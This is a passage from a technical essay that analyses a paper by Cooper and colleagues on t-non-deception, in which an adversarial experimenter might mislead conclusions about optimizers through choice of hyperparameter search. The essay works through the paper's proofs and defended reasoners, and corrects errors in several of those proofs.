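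The axioms leave out B p → p, so conclusions may be false. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner accurate if it never believes anything false. An accurate reasoner is consistent, because p and ¬p cannot both be true, but a consistent reasoner can be wrong about every experiment it has seen. Cooper and colleagues say in their appendix that they omit the formula because they want to run a search before concluding anything. That reason doesn't fit the formula, because B p already means that the reasoner has concluded p, perhaps after a careful search.

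### The definition

A reasoner is t-non-deceptive if, for every formula p,

¬(◇_t B p ∧ ◇_t B ¬p)

Under t-non-deception, if some strategy using at most t compute on average is certain to make the reasoner conclude p, then no strategy within the same limit is certain to make it conclude ¬p. Consistency rules out opposite conclusions from one set of logs, and t-non-deception extends this to different sets of logs the adversary could have produced.

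The adversary can use its whole budget for either conclusion, because it only ever carries out one of the two strategies. If it takes two hours to lead the reasoner to p and three to lead it to ¬p, the reasoner is deceptive for any budget of three hours or more, even if the budget is less than the five-hour sum.

The adversary starts with no logs. If it already had one log that supports p and one that supports ¬p, it could erase either of them without using any compute, so limiting its computing time would make no difference.

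Checking the basic claims one by one is not enough to rule out deception. Let p be "SGD beats Adam" and q be "heavy ball beats Adam". Suppose some logs lead the reasoner to conclude both, while others lead it to conclude that at least one is false, but not which one. The adversary can then make the reasoner conclude neither ¬p nor ¬q, but it can make the reasoner conclude either p ∧ q or ¬(p ∧ q), so the reasoner is deceptive.

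Non-deception also depends on which searches the framework allows. Cooper and colleagues treat the search procedures and F as a pair, which they call an epistemic hyperparameter optimization procedure. If F is fixed, adding search settings gives the adversary more strategies without removing any. A reasoner that is non-deceptive on a narrow range of learning rates can therefore be deceptive on a wider one.

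A larger budget t makes the guarantee stronger, since the adversary can still do everything it could do with a smaller one. If t is shorter than the quickest search, every consistent reasoner passes, because the adversary cannot be certain of producing even one log. "Non-deceptive" therefore means little unless t is specified.

The definition lets the adversary choose whether the reasoner reaches a conclusion at all. If the reasoner would conclude a true claim p from some log, the adversary can erase the log so that the reasoner reaches no conclusion about p. A researcher who withholds an unwelcome result does the same thing, and being t-non-deceptive does not protect a reasoner against it.

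Cooper and colleagues argue that if an adversary could have brought about either conclusion, we cannot claim to know p even when we have concluded it, because the adversary might control our belief. Under this definition, not being deceived is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since the conclusion may still be false.

### The MNIST reversal

The February 2021 version of the paper applies the definition to the MNIST experiment (the final version uses the VGG16 reversal instead). Let p be the claim that logistic regression on MNIST does better with Nesterov momentum than with heavy ball. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Given enough time, well-tuned versions of both optimizers should reach the same minimum, so "better" here means a better model after a fixed amount of training.

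The earlier search on the fine grid (about 2 hours 20 minutes) leads the reasoner to p, and the one on the coarse grid (about 1 hour 10 minutes) leads it to ¬p. In both cases F picks the optimizer with the best test accuracy and checks that the difference is statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that reaching both conclusions violates t-non-deception.

If both strategies always work, the violation begins at t = 2 hours 20 minutes, the time the slower one takes. But ◇_t requires success with probability 1, so if the fine grid leads to p only with probability q, retrying until it does takes 140/q minutes on average.

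One successful search is weak evidence about q. If q were 5%, a single try would succeed one time in twenty, so one success cannot rule out 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. More repeats quickly narrow the range of plausible values. The table gives the lowest q that remains plausible if every repeat of the fine-grid search leads to p, and the average compute needed at that q.

| Repeats, all leading to p | Lowest plausible q | Average cost of B p |
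|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 46 h 40 min |
| 5 | 55% | 4 h 15 min |
| 10 | 74% | 3 h 9 min |
| 20 | 86% | 2 h 43 min |

The significance test provides some of this evidence, since it indicates that the winner did not depend on a lucky seed, but it does not determine q. If a result barely reaches significance and the measured difference is the true one, a repeat reaches significance about half the time. At that rate, the fine-grid strategy would take 4 hours 40 minutes on average. The error bars in the experiment were within 0.2%, so the true average is probably closer to 2 hours 20 minutes.

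The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a day of computing is more than enough for deception, though it does not establish the exact budget at which deception begins. Few people would consider a day unreasonable for such a comparison.

It also shows that one of the two grids led to a false conclusion, although the reversal alone doesn't show which. If "better" means a higher test accuracy at the best allowed learning rate after the same amount of training, then Nesterov either is better or it isn't.

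### Non-deceptive and wrong

A reasoner can avoid contradictions and still be wrong. Suppose a reasoner never looks at an experiment and concludes a false claim p and its logical consequences whatever logs it sees. As long as p is not a contradiction, this is a consistent Type 1 reasoner. F(L) is the same for every L, so the adversary can never get it to reach opposite conclusions at different times. The reasoner is therefore t-non-deceptive for every t.

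Even if nobody reasons like this, a reasoner who follows the evidence can end up in the same position when the evidence against a false claim takes a lot of compute to find. Suppose optimizer K is better than J, but K needs an unusual learning rate. A coarse grid search takes one hour and always shows J ahead. The learning rate at which K wins appears only in a much finer grid, which takes 100 hours. The reasoner relies only on the search they are shown, so if they see the coarse one, they wrongly conclude that J is better.

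In one hour, the adversary can make this reasoner conclude that J is better, which is false. Even with its full budget of 50 hours, it cannot make the reasoner conclude the opposite. The reasoner is therefore 50-non-deceptive, even though anyone can easily mislead it. An honest researcher with 50 hours would make the same mistake and would see no reversal to warn them.

A budget of 100 hours would expose the problem in this example, but a larger budget doesn't always help. If the allowed settings leave out the learning rate that K needs, every search favours J, however long the adversary searches. In the VGG16 comparison, allowing only the 2017 grids and the default ε would have had roughly this effect. A bug in the shared training code could have the same effect.

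In the introduction to the final version, Cooper and colleagues say they do not claim to establish which algorithm is actually better. They were less careful in the February version, where they wrote that reproducibility "does not guarantee that those results are actually correct" and then presented the new framework as a way to address this. The examples above show that non-deception does not guarantee correct results either.

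### t-soundness

The 2021 paper has no name for the property these reasoners lack. A suitable one is t-soundness, because cryptographers call a proof system sound if a cheating prover cannot convince anyone of a false statement. A reasoner is t-sound for a claim p if:

if p is false, then ¬◇_t B p

This is meant for claims whose truth does not depend on the logs, such as claims about how good an optimizer is. For these claims, t-soundness for both p and ¬p implies t-non-deception for p:

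1. Either p is false or ¬p is false.
2. If p is false, t-soundness for p gives ¬◇_t B p.
3. If ¬p is false, t-soundness for ¬p gives ¬◇_t B ¬p.
4. In both cases, at least one of ◇_t B p and ◇_t B ¬p is false, so they are not both true.

The proof needs t-soundness for both p and ¬p. If p is true, t-soundness for p holds automatically, so it doesn't prevent the adversary from bringing about both B p and B ¬p.

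The converse fails. The reasoner who always concludes a false p is t-non-deceptive for every t but is not t-sound for p for any t. The reasoner with the coarse grid is 50-non-deceptive but is not even 1-sound for the claim that J is better.

t-non-deception has a practical advantage over t-soundness. To show that a reasoner is unsound, we have to know that the claim it was led to is false, and researchers run experiments because they don't know whether such claims are true. To show that it is deceptive, we only need two strategies that lead it to opposite conclusions. By the proof above, such a pair also shows that the reasoner is unsound for p or for ¬p. The MNIST reversal provides such a pair, so we can show that the reasoner is deceptive without knowing which optimizer is better.

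The proof fails for claims that logs can change. Let p be "there is at least one log", and suppose a reasoner checks the logs and reports the truth. With no logs it concludes ¬p, and after one search it concludes p. The adversary can bring about both conclusions, so the reasoner violates t-non-deception even though it is never wrong. Cooper and colleagues state their axiom for any formula p. One of their examples of a basic claim, that the best log for J has a lower loss than the best log for K, has the same problem, because each search can change which loss is lower. The axiom makes sense only if restricted to claims about the algorithms themselves.

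The condition for t-soundness also needs a different form for claims whose truth depends on the logs. A better version is ¬◇_t(¬p ∧ B p), which means that the adversary cannot bring about a situation in which the reasoner believes p and p is false. The reasoner who reports whether there is a log meets this condition. When the truth of p does not depend on the logs, the two versions are equivalent.

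A reasoner can have both properties without being useful. One who believes only tautologies is t-sound and t-non-deceptive for every t but learns nothing from any experiment. A good defence must therefore also let the reasoner reach conclusions when the evidence is strong.

### Reproducibility

A result is reproducible if other people can rerun the search and get the same numbers. Every log in this framework meets that standard, because it contains the code, the search settings and the seed. Both MNIST searches are reproducible, but they support opposite conclusions. Cooper and colleagues call reproducibility "necessary, but not sufficient" for robust results.

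Repeating the search with new seeds is a stricter test. It catches conclusions that depend on luck, but it would probably not have caught the MNIST reversal, because each grid is likely to produce the same winner again. A team that chose its own grid would have a better chance of finding the reversal.

A reasoner can also be t-non-deceptive yet fail the test with new seeds. In the earlier example of two equally matched optimizers, each one-hour search picks a winner at random, so a repeat reverses the conclusion half the time. Repeating the search until it picks a particular winner takes two hours on average. For any budget below two hours, then, this reasoner is t-non-deceptive and t-sound about which optimizer is better, although half of its conclusions are wrong.

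## Building a defended reasoner, and the proof that it works

A defended reasoner starts from an ordinary one and drops the conclusions that an adversary could have reversed. Cooper and colleagues call the ordinary reasoner naive and write B_n p for "the naive reasoner concludes p". They assume that it is a consistent Type 1 reasoner. Apart from that it can follow any rule, such as picking the optimizer with the best test accuracy. They then define the defended reasoner B_* by

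B_* p ≡ B_n p ∧ ¬◇_t B_n ¬p

So B_* concludes p if the naive reasoner concludes p and the adversary cannot, within budget t, get the naive reasoner to conclude ¬p.

In the MNIST experiment, the fine grid led to the conclusion that Nesterov beats heavy ball, and the coarse grid led to the opposite. The coarse grid takes a little over an hour to run, and the fine grid also fits within a day. So when t is one day, B_* concludes nothing about the two optimizers from either log, because an experimenter could have run the other grid instead.

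Both halves of the definition refer to the displayed logs. B_n p depends on what the naive reasoner concludes from them, and ◇_t B_n ¬p is about an adversary who starts with the same logs and can use up to t more compute. Erasing logs takes no compute, so B_* does not conclude p if any subset of the displayed logs would lead the naive reasoner to ¬p. This part of the condition is easy to check. Suppose a researcher publishes ten logs and the naive reasoner averages them and concludes p, although one of the ten would have led it to ¬p on its own. An adversary could erase the other nine, so B_* does not conclude p.

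If we required, for extra safety, that the adversary be unable to stop the naive reasoner from concluding p, the defended reasoner would believe only tautologies, because the adversary can block any other conclusion by erasing everything.

B_* concludes only what the naive reasoner concludes, so it is t-sound whenever the naive reasoner is. If the naive reasoner is led to a false conclusion, the most B_* can do is withhold it.

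### The proof, line by line

The proof assumes that the adversary can bring about both B_* p and B_* ¬p and derives a contradiction. The adversary starts with no logs, and every ◇_t at the front of a line refers to that starting point.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ◇_t B_* p and ◇_t B_* ¬p | assumption |
| 2 | B_* p → ¬◇_t B_n ¬p | second half of the definition of B_* |
| 3 | ◇_t ¬◇_t B_n ¬p | lines 1 and 2, monotonicity |
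| 4 | ¬◇_t B_n ¬p | line 3, axiom 5 |
| 5 | B_* ¬p → B_n ¬p | first half of the definition, applied to ¬p |
| 6 | ◇_t B_n ¬p | lines 1 and 5, monotonicity |
| 7 | contradiction | lines 4 and 6 |

Lines 2 and 5 follow from the definition of B_* alone, so they hold for every set of logs, and monotonicity therefore applies to them. The paper derives line 6 from the law for "and", which also works but isn't needed.

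Line 4 is the only difficult step. It uses the reduction

◇_t ¬◇_t a → ¬◇_t a

with B_n ¬p in place of a. In words, if the adversary can reach a position from which a is out of its reach, then a was out of its reach to begin with. This is a case of the paper's version of axiom 5, ◇_s □_t p → □_t p, since □_t ¬a means the same as ¬◇_t a.

The February 2021 version of the paper correctly attributes the step to "modal ax. 5". The final version labels it "Symmetry", but the pattern of arrows behind axiom 5 is standardly called "Euclidean", as in NTUA's graduate course slides, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2021).

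The final version also prints a different rule beside the step, ◇_t ◇_t a → ◇_t a. This rule doesn't fit line 3, which has a negation between the two operators, and it is false under Definition 5. Suppose a reasoner concludes p only after seeing two logs, and each search takes an hour. With no logs, ◇_1 ◇_1 B p is true, because after one hour the adversary has one log and needs only one more hour. But ◇_1 B p is false, because the two searches take two hours. The correct rule adds the budgets and gives ◇_2 B p. The error doesn't affect the proof, because the surrounding text explains the reduction that the proof needs.

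Cooper repeats the construction and the proof step for step in the 2024 dissertation, including the "Symmetry" label and the misprinted rule. Cooper draws two conclusions from the proof. The first is that a defended reasoner "is always possible", which is true, though a reasoner who believes only tautologies is enough to show it. The second is that the proof works without reference to the underlying semantics, meaning the details of what the adversary can do, which is wrong because line 4 depends on those details.

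### Why the reduction holds for an adversary with no logs

The appendix defends axiom 5 informally. If the adversary cannot bring about p in time t, it says, "then that's the end of it", whatever operators come before. This treats what is possible within t as a fixed fact, but under Definition 5 it depends on which logs the adversary holds. The reduction therefore needs an argument of its own, and for an adversary who starts with nothing there is a short one:

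1. Suppose a is possible within t from no logs, so some plan is certain to bring it about at an average cost of at most t.
2. Whatever logs the adversary has later, it can erase them all for free.
3. It can then carry out the plan from step 1 with seeds it has not used, at the same average cost.
4. So a is possible within t from every set of logs.
5. No strategy can then lead to logs from which a is not possible within t, so ◇_t ¬◇_t a is false.

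By contraposition, if ◇_t ¬◇_t a is true when there are no logs, then ◇_t a is false there, which is the reduction. The argument assumes that the adversary keeps track of which seeds it has used and that the naive reasoner doesn't depend on which seed a log came from. Both assumptions are mild. The proof applies the reduction only at the starting point, so it doesn't have to hold anywhere else.

Step 2 relies on the adversary being able to erase searches. Without that ability the adversary is weaker, but the defended reasoner can become deceptive. Suppose a registry permanently records every search. One search always leads the naive reasoner to p and another always leads it to ¬p. Each takes an hour, and the naive reasoner concludes nothing when the logs disagree. After the first search, the adversary can no longer get the naive reasoner to conclude ¬p, because the log for p will always be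 visible. So ¬◇_t B_n ¬p is true and B_* concludes p. If only the second search is run, B_* concludes ¬p for the same reason.

This example follows from the definitions and does not appear in the paper. It suggests a small repair. The defended reasoner can consider what an adversary could have brought about starting from the empty set instead of from the displayed logs. It then concludes p if B_n p holds for the displayed logs and ◇_t B_n ¬p is false for the empty set. The proof no longer needs axiom 5. If the adversary could lead the defended reasoner to p, then it could not lead the naive reasoner to ¬p from the empty set. But if it could also lead the defended reasoner to ¬p, then it could lead the naive reasoner there from the empty set, which is a contradiction. The repair works whether or not the adversary can erase logs.

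### An adversary who already has logs

Neither version is safe against an adversary who starts with a stock of logs. A counterexample also comes from the definitions. Suppose the budget is 50 hours and the adversary holds two logs, one that leads the naive reasoner to p and one that leads it to ¬p. Producing either kind takes 100 hours on average. The naive reasoner concludes nothing from the two logs together.

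If the adversary erases the second log, only the log for p remains. The naive reasoner concludes p. A log for ¬p would now take 100 hours to produce, so ◇_50 B_n ¬p is false and B_* concludes p as well. If the adversary erases the first log instead, B_* concludes ¬p. The adversary can get either conclusion without using any compute, so B_* is deceptive from this starting point.

Line 4 fails. When both logs are available, ◇_50 ¬◇_50 B_n ¬p is true, because erasing the log for ¬p makes that conclusion unreachable within 50 hours. But ◇_50 B_n ¬p is also true, because the adversary could erase the other log instead. The position with both logs has an arrow to each position with one log, but getting from one of these to the other takes 100 hours, so the arrows are not Euclidean. Asking what is possible from scratch doesn't help either, since neither conclusion can be reached from scratch within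 50 hours.

A research group with years of old runs on its disks is in this position, and so is anyone who can download other people's logs. The remedy is to count the stock as part of the budget. Suppose a stock like the adversary's takes c hours on average to collect from nothing, and the adversary may spend s more hours on new searches. If it can lead B_* to both conclusions from the stock, then by the law for two budgets in a row it can lead B_* to both from nothing within c + s. The proof rules this out if t is at least c + s. In the example, c is 200 hours, so a budget of 200 hours is enough for an adversary who runs nothing new. (In fact 100 would do, because B_* would then withhold both conclusions.)

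The time to count is the average time needed to collect such logs, which may be far more than the adversary spent. Suppose a one-hour search leads the naive reasoner to p with a probability of 1%, to ¬p with a probability of 1%, and otherwise to nothing. Neither conclusion counts as possible within 50 hours. Yet an adversary who runs 50 searches has about a 15% chance of getting at least one log of each kind, and can then choose which conclusion B_* reaches. Collecting both kinds takes 150 hours on average, but this adversary has spent only 50. The guarantee still holds as stated, because it excludes only strategies that are certain to succeed when the adversary starts with no logs.

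### Is B_* still a Type 1 reasoner?

Ideally, B_* would obey the Type 1 rules too. Consistency carries over from the naive reasoner, because if B_* concluded both p and ¬p from the same logs, the naive reasoner would have too.

B_* also believes every tautology. The naive reasoner believes them all and is consistent, so no logs can lead it to the negation of one. B_* believes anything that follows from a *single* one of its conclusions, too. Suppose B_* concludes p, and q follows from p. The naive reasoner then concludes q. If the adversary could lead the naive reasoner to ¬q, the adversary could also lead it to ¬p, which the definition excludes.

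The rule can fail for modus ponens, which uses two conclusions at once. The following example, also derived from the definitions, has four optimizers, W, X, Y and Z, and a budget of one hour. Only two searches fit into that budget. The first compares W, X and Y on one grid, and the second compares Y, Z and W on another. Each search gives the same ranking every time it is run, but W beats Y on the first grid and Y beats W on the second. The naive reasoner relies on one log at a time and assumes that if one optimizer beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third.

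| | From the first log | From the second log |
|---|---|---|
| Naive reasoner | W beats X, X beats Y, W beats Y | Y beats Z, Z beats W, Y beats W |
| Defended reasoner | W beats X, X beats Y | Y beats Z, Z beats W |

Let p be "W beats X" and q be "W beats Y". B_* accepts p and p → q without accepting q. From the first log, it concludes p, because the only other search within the compute limit doesn't include X and so cannot lead the naive reasoner to ¬p. It also concludes p → q, which follows from "X beats Y". The second log cannot lead the naive reasoner to the negation, "W beats X but not Y", because it contains no information about whether W beats X. But B_* does not conclude q, because the second log leads the naive reasoner to ¬q.

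Restoring the missing conclusions by hand would let the adversary deceive readers again. A reader will infer that W beats Y from the first pair of defended conclusions, and that Y beats W from the second, and the adversary can bring about either pair within an hour. So the guarantee covers each conclusion of B_* separately, but it doesn't cover arguments that combine two of them, and researchers normally combine published results in this way.

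The loss of closure also conflicts with the paper's own definition. Cooper and colleagues call a procedure t-non-deceptive if it satisfies *all* their axioms, including the Type 1 axioms for belief. In the four-optimizer example, B_* satisfies the axiom that rules out deception but not the one for modus ponens, so the proof doesn't quite establish that B_* is t-non-deceptive under this stricter wording. Not all defended reasoners have this defect. The version based on random search keeps only the conclusions that several closed sets share, and those shared conclusions also form a closed set.

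### Why B_* is hard to compute

Cooper and colleagues present the construction as an illustration and concede that it may be impractical, because it is hard to tell whether ◇_t B_n ¬p is true. A single strategy is enough to show that it is true, but showing that it is false requires ruling out every strategy within the budget. B_* has to do this before it can conclude anything substantive.

Even simple cases allow many strategies. If an experimenter may choose any six learning rates from a list of 100, there are about 1.2 billion possible grids. For grid search, the researcher can train each optimizer once at all 100 learning rates and work out the result of every grid from those runs. For two optimizers this takes 200 training runs instead of 12, before any repeats with new seeds. It also makes B_* nearly redundant, because the researcher then knows how each optimizer does at its best learning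 rate on the list, which is what the comparison was meant to find out.

Chance makes the honest researcher's task even harder. Suppose each search takes an hour, t is 100 hours, and the researcher wants to confirm that a particular choice of search settings does not make ¬p possible within t. They have to show that these settings lead to ¬p less than 1% of the time. Even if ¬p never turns up, it takes 299 searches to establish this at the usual 95% confidence level. The researcher therefore uses about three times the adversary's compute to check one choice of settings, and there may be very many choices. A usable defence must use much less compute than the adversary has, and the random-search version is an attempt at this.

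### Larger budgets mean fewer conclusions

Raising t can make ◇_t B_n ¬p true but never false, so B_* can only lose conclusions. If the quickest way to lead the naive reasoner to ¬p takes c hours on average, B_* no longer concludes p once t reaches c.

How much B_* can still conclude depends heavily on which search settings are allowed. Suppose the experimenter may choose a separate grid for each optimizer, as the 2017 team did for SGD and Adam, with no restrictions on the grids. They can then give SGD only bad learning rates and Adam good ones, or the other way round. B_* will conclude that SGD is better only if SGD on its worst grid within the compute limit still beats Adam on its best. Few comparisons between serious methods would pass, even with a small t.

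A conclusion can survive without being reliable, as in the earlier example of the unusual learning rate. K is better than J, but J always comes out ahead in the one-hour coarse search, and K comes out ahead only in the 100-hour fine search. The table gives the conclusions of B_* for different budgets.

| Budget t | Shown the coarse search | Shown the fine search |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 hour | J is better (false) | K is better (true) |
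| 1 hour to just under 100 hours | J is better (false) | nothing |
| 100 hours or more | nothing | nothing |

For any budget in the middle row, B_* can be led to the false conclusion but not to the true one, even by the search that settles the matter. The definition depends only on how much compute it would take to reach the opposite conclusion, not on how good a search is. It therefore protects claims that take a lot of compute to contradict, which here means the false one.

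B_*'s answer depends so much on the budget that a plain yes or no leaves out useful information. A researcher could instead report the largest budget at which B_* still concludes p, or a lower bound on it. If the report said "Adam beats SGD, and the opposite conclusion would take at least 400 hours to reach", readers could apply their own idea of a reasonable budget. Cooper and colleagues mention a related idea in their appendix, theories in which a belief has a numerical strength that changes with new evidence, but leave the connection for future work.

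## Defended random search: the theorem and what it costs

To use the general construction, a researcher has to work out what an adversary could have shown with other searches, which is rarely practical. Cooper and colleagues give a defence for random search that avoids this problem. The researcher runs one long search and accepts a conclusion only if every part of the search supports it, so an adversary would need the same lucky result many times in a row.

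### One log, split into groups

The defence, Definition 7 in the paper, starts from a naive reasoner who draws conclusions from a random search with K trials. (K is a number here, not the optimizer of that name.) The defended reasoner B_* works as follows:

1. If it sees anything other than a single log with exactly K·R trials, it concludes nothing.
2. Otherwise it splits the log into R groups of K trials each.
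3. It works out what the naive reasoner would conclude from each group alone, and keeps only the conclusions that all R groups share.

With K = 10 and R = 14, for example, the researcher runs 140 trials. If thirteen groups favour SGD and one favours Adam, B_* concludes nothing about the two.

B_* never concludes both p and ¬p from the same log, because the naive reasoner would have to do so on every group.

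The split is legitimate because each trial in a random search is an independent draw from the same distribution, so any K of them form a random search of their own. A grid search can't be split this way, because cutting a grid of six learning rates into three pairs would produce three searches of different parts of the range. The rule for splitting also has to be fixed in advance, for instance by the order in which the trials ran. Otherwise, an experimenter could look at the results and put one very good run for the favoured optimizer into each group.

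Requiring a single log matters just as much. Suppose a group of K trials leads the naive reasoner to p 73% of the time, and B_* needs 14 groups that agree. If the adversary could assemble the 14 groups from separate searches, it would run one group at a time and erase those that didn't lead to p, which would take about 19 groups on average. With a single log, it has to accept or erase all 14 groups together. All 14 lead to p only about 1.2% of the time, so the adversary needs about 80 complete logs on average, or 1,124 groups.

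### Limiting how far the adversary can steer a search

Repetition alone does not protect the reasoner. If one allowed distribution always produces p and another always produces ¬p, the adversary gets either conclusion from a single log, however many groups it contains. The theorem therefore assumes that the allowed distributions are similar. It measures their similarity by the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, write as

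D_∞(μ‖ν) = ln sup μ(A)/ν(A)

where μ and ν are two distributions and the supremum runs over all events A. To compute it, one finds the event whose probability under μ exceeds its probability under ν by the largest factor, and takes the natural logarithm of that factor. Rényi divergences form a family indexed by a number called the order. They never decrease as the order rises, so the infinite order is the strictest.

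Suppose a search uses only the learning rates 0.1 and 0.01. The probability of picking 0.1 is 60% under distribution μ and 40% under ν. The largest factor is 60/40 = 1.5, so the divergence is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The theorem requires that D_∞(μ‖ν) is at most some constant γ (unrelated to the momentum constant) for any two allowed distributions μ and ν. This means that μ(A) ≤ e^γ · ν(A) for every event A. The condition covers every pair in both orders, so it also limits how much the probability of an event can fall. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) treats this two-way version as a distance, which equals the largest gap between ln μ(A) and ln ν(A).

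The divergences of independent draws add, as van Erven and Harremoës prove, so the bound for a group of K trials is γK. In the example, three draws of 0.1 in a row have probability 0.216 under μ and 0.064 under ν, a ratio of 1.5³. The adversary's influence on a group therefore grows exponentially with its size.

The naive reasoner looks at test accuracies, which depend on the random numbers used in training as well as on the hyperparameters. This extra randomness is harmless because, as Van Erven and Harremoës show, if the same random process turns hyperparameters into results under both distributions, the divergence between the results is no larger than that between the hyperparameters.

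The first version of the paper assumes a single training algorithm for simplicity. To compare two optimizers, one can define a trial as drawing hyperparameters for each and then training once with each. If the adversary may choose the two distributions separately, one has to add the two values of γ.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that B_* is t-non-deceptive if

R ≥ √(t · exp(γK) / K)

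Here t is the number of trials the adversary can run, so t/K is the number of groups. (If some trials are quicker than others, t should be measured in units of the quickest.) A complete log has K·R trials. For fixed K and γ, the length of the researcher's log therefore grows only as the square root of t.

For a claim p, let Q be the highest probability, over all allowed distributions, that a group of K trials leads the naive reasoner to p. Let Q_¬ be the corresponding maximum for ¬p. The two maxima may come from different distributions, so they can add up to more than 1. Let x = exp(−γK), which equals 1 if only one distribution is allowed and gets closer to 0 as the adversary gains influence.

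The opening steps show that Q and Q_¬ cannot both be close to 1.

1. Take any allowed distribution, and let q be the probability that a group drawn from it leads to p. The naive reasoner never concludes both p and ¬p, so the group leads to ¬p with probability at most 1 − q.
2. Switching to another allowed distribution multiplies the probability of ¬p by at most exp(γK). So Q_¬ ≤ exp(γK) · (1 − q).
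3. This holds for every allowed distribution, including those with q as close to Q as we like. Therefore 1 − Q ≥ x·Q_¬.
4. The same argument with p and ¬p exchanged gives 1 − Q_¬ ≥ x·Q.
5. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives Q + Q_¬ ≤ 2/(1 + x).

For instance, if γK = 1, x is about 0.37 and the sum is at most 1.46. The adversary may be able to get each conclusion from 73% of groups, but it cannot exceed 73% for both conclusions.

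The rest of the argument turns these probabilities into costs.

6. All groups in a log come from the same distribution and are independent, so a log leads B_* to p with probability at most Q^R. Each log costs K·R trials, so a strategy that is certain to succeed needs at least K·R/Q^R trials on average. For ¬p it needs at least K·R/Q_¬^R.
7. Suppose the adversary can bring about both conclusions within t. Both costs are then at most t, so Q and Q_¬ are each at least (KR/t)^(1/R).
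8. Their sum is at least twice that, and by step 5 it is at most 2/(1 + x). So (KR/t)^(1/R) ≤ 1/(1 + x).

The proof must still show that step 8 is impossible when R is as large as the theorem requires. For this the paper uses the inequality 1/(1 + x) ≤ exp(−x), which is backwards. Since 1 + x is never more than exp(x), its reciprocal is never less than exp(−x). At x = 1, for example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 0.37.

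A weaker inequality is true and still suffices. For x between 0 and 1, 1/(1 + x) ≤ 2^(−x). The two sides are equal at x = 0 and x = 1, and in between log₂(1 + x) lies above the straight line x because the logarithm is concave. Since x is exp(−γK), it is always in this range. The proof can then continue much as in the paper:

9. From step 8, (KR/t)^(1/R) ≤ 2^(−x).
10. Raise both sides to the power 1/x, and write β for R·x. This gives (KR/t)^(1/β) ≤ 1/2.
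11. Set R to the value in the theorem, which is √(t/(Kx)). Then KR/t equals 1/β, and the inequality becomes (1/β)^(1/β) ≤ 1/2.
12. For positive y, the smallest value of y^y is about 0.69, reached at y = 1/e. So the inequality in step 11 is false, and the adversary cannot bring about both conclusions.

The paper's version has 1/e, about 0.37, where the repaired one has 1/2. Both are below 0.69, so the theorem still holds with the same formula for R. Larger values of R also work, because Step 8 is equivalent to K·R·(1 + x)^R ≤ t and the left side grows with R, so if the inequality fails for one R, it fails for every larger R. Cooper reprints the proof in the 2024 dissertation without correcting the backwards inequality.

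The proof also assumes, although the theorem does not state it, that the naive reasoner judges a group by its trials alone. Step 2 needs this assumption because it compares the probability of the same event under two distributions. But a log also includes its search settings, including the distribution, so a reasoner could conclude p whenever the log lists μ and ¬p whenever it lists ν. Both Q and Q_¬ would then be 1, and the adversary could get either conclusion from one log even if μ and ν were almost identical. A researcher can prevent this by hiding the name of the distribution from the naive reasoner.

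### A sharper condition

Steps 1 to 8 already contain a better result than the theorem. They show that if the adversary can deceive B_*, then K·R·(1 + x)^R ≤ t. So B_* is t-non-deceptive whenever

K · R · (1 + exp(−γK))^R > t

This does not depend on the faulty inequality or its repair. The table compares the two conditions for an adversary who has enough compute for 1,000 groups of K trials.

| γK | Largest factor by which the adversary can change a group's probabilities | Groups needed, Theorem 1 | Groups needed, sharper condition |
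|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 53 | 14 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 86 | 29 |
| 5 | 148 | 386 | 224 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1,048 | 587 |

In the last row, the theorem requires a log of 1,048 groups, but the adversary has enough compute for only 1,000. Any consistent reasoner who insisted on a log that long would be safe, with or without groups, because the adversary could not complete even one. The theorem becomes trivial in this way once exp(γK) exceeds t/K. With a budget of 1,000 groups, this happens when γK is above 6.9. The sharper condition requires 587 groups, so a single log would still use 59% of the adversary's budget.

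For small γK, the difference between the conditions widens as the budget grows. If the adversary can try a million groups and γK is 1, the theorem requires 1,649 groups and the sharper condition requires 33. The required number of groups grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the adversary's budget, which is slower than the square root that Cooper and colleagues present as an advantage for the honest researcher. Guarding against an adversary with a deadline therefore takes few extra groups. Keeping its chance of success below 5% means multiplying the budget by 20, which raises the number of groups from 14 to 22.

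The paper's adversary always runs a search to the end, but a real experimenter can watch the trials come in and abandon the search as soon as one group gives the wrong answer. With R groups per search, the experimenter then needs an average of at least (1 + x) + (1 + x)² + … + (1 + x)^R groups, instead of R·(1 + x)^R. For γK = 1 and a budget of 1,000 groups, stopping early raises the number of groups the researcher needs from 14 to 18. The theorem's figures are large enough to cover this case in every row of the table.

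When K is 1, the sharper condition cannot be improved in general. Suppose there are two possible learning rates. The first always makes J win, and the second always makes K's rival result win. Let μ pick the first with probability 1/(1 + x), and let ν pick the second with the same probability. The costs in step 6 are then exactly R·(1 + x)^R for each conclusion.

For larger groups, the condition is stricter than necessary. A probability can change by the full factor exp(γK) only if all K trials are of the most lopsided kind, and in most groups they are not. Comparing the trials to tosses of a biased coin gives a better bound.

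Let a = e^γ/(1 + e^γ), which is about 73% when γ = 1. For any two allowed distributions μ and ν that satisfy the bound, there are two other distributions, U and V, such that drawing from μ amounts to tossing a coin that lands heads with probability a and then drawing from U on heads and V on tails. Drawing from ν is the same with a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − a. (The formula for U is (aμ − (1 − a)ν)/(2a − 1), which is never negative because μ is never smaller than e^(−γ)·ν. V is the same with μ and ν exchanged.)

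So K trials give no more information about which distribution the adversary used than K coin tosses would. For odd K, the best guess follows the majority of the tosses. Let m be the probability that this guess is right. At least one of Q and Q_¬ is at most m, because otherwise the naive reasoner's verdict would identify the distribution more reliably than the best possible guess. B_* is therefore t-non-deceptive whenever K·R/m^R > t.

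With γ = 1 and five trials per group, m is about 87.6%, and a budget of 1,000 groups requires 28 groups instead of the theorem's 224. With seven trials per group, it requires 36 instead of 587. This tighter bound follows from the theorem's assumptions but does not appear in the paper. For a fixed γ, the number of groups still grows exponentially with K.

### What unanimity costs an honest researcher

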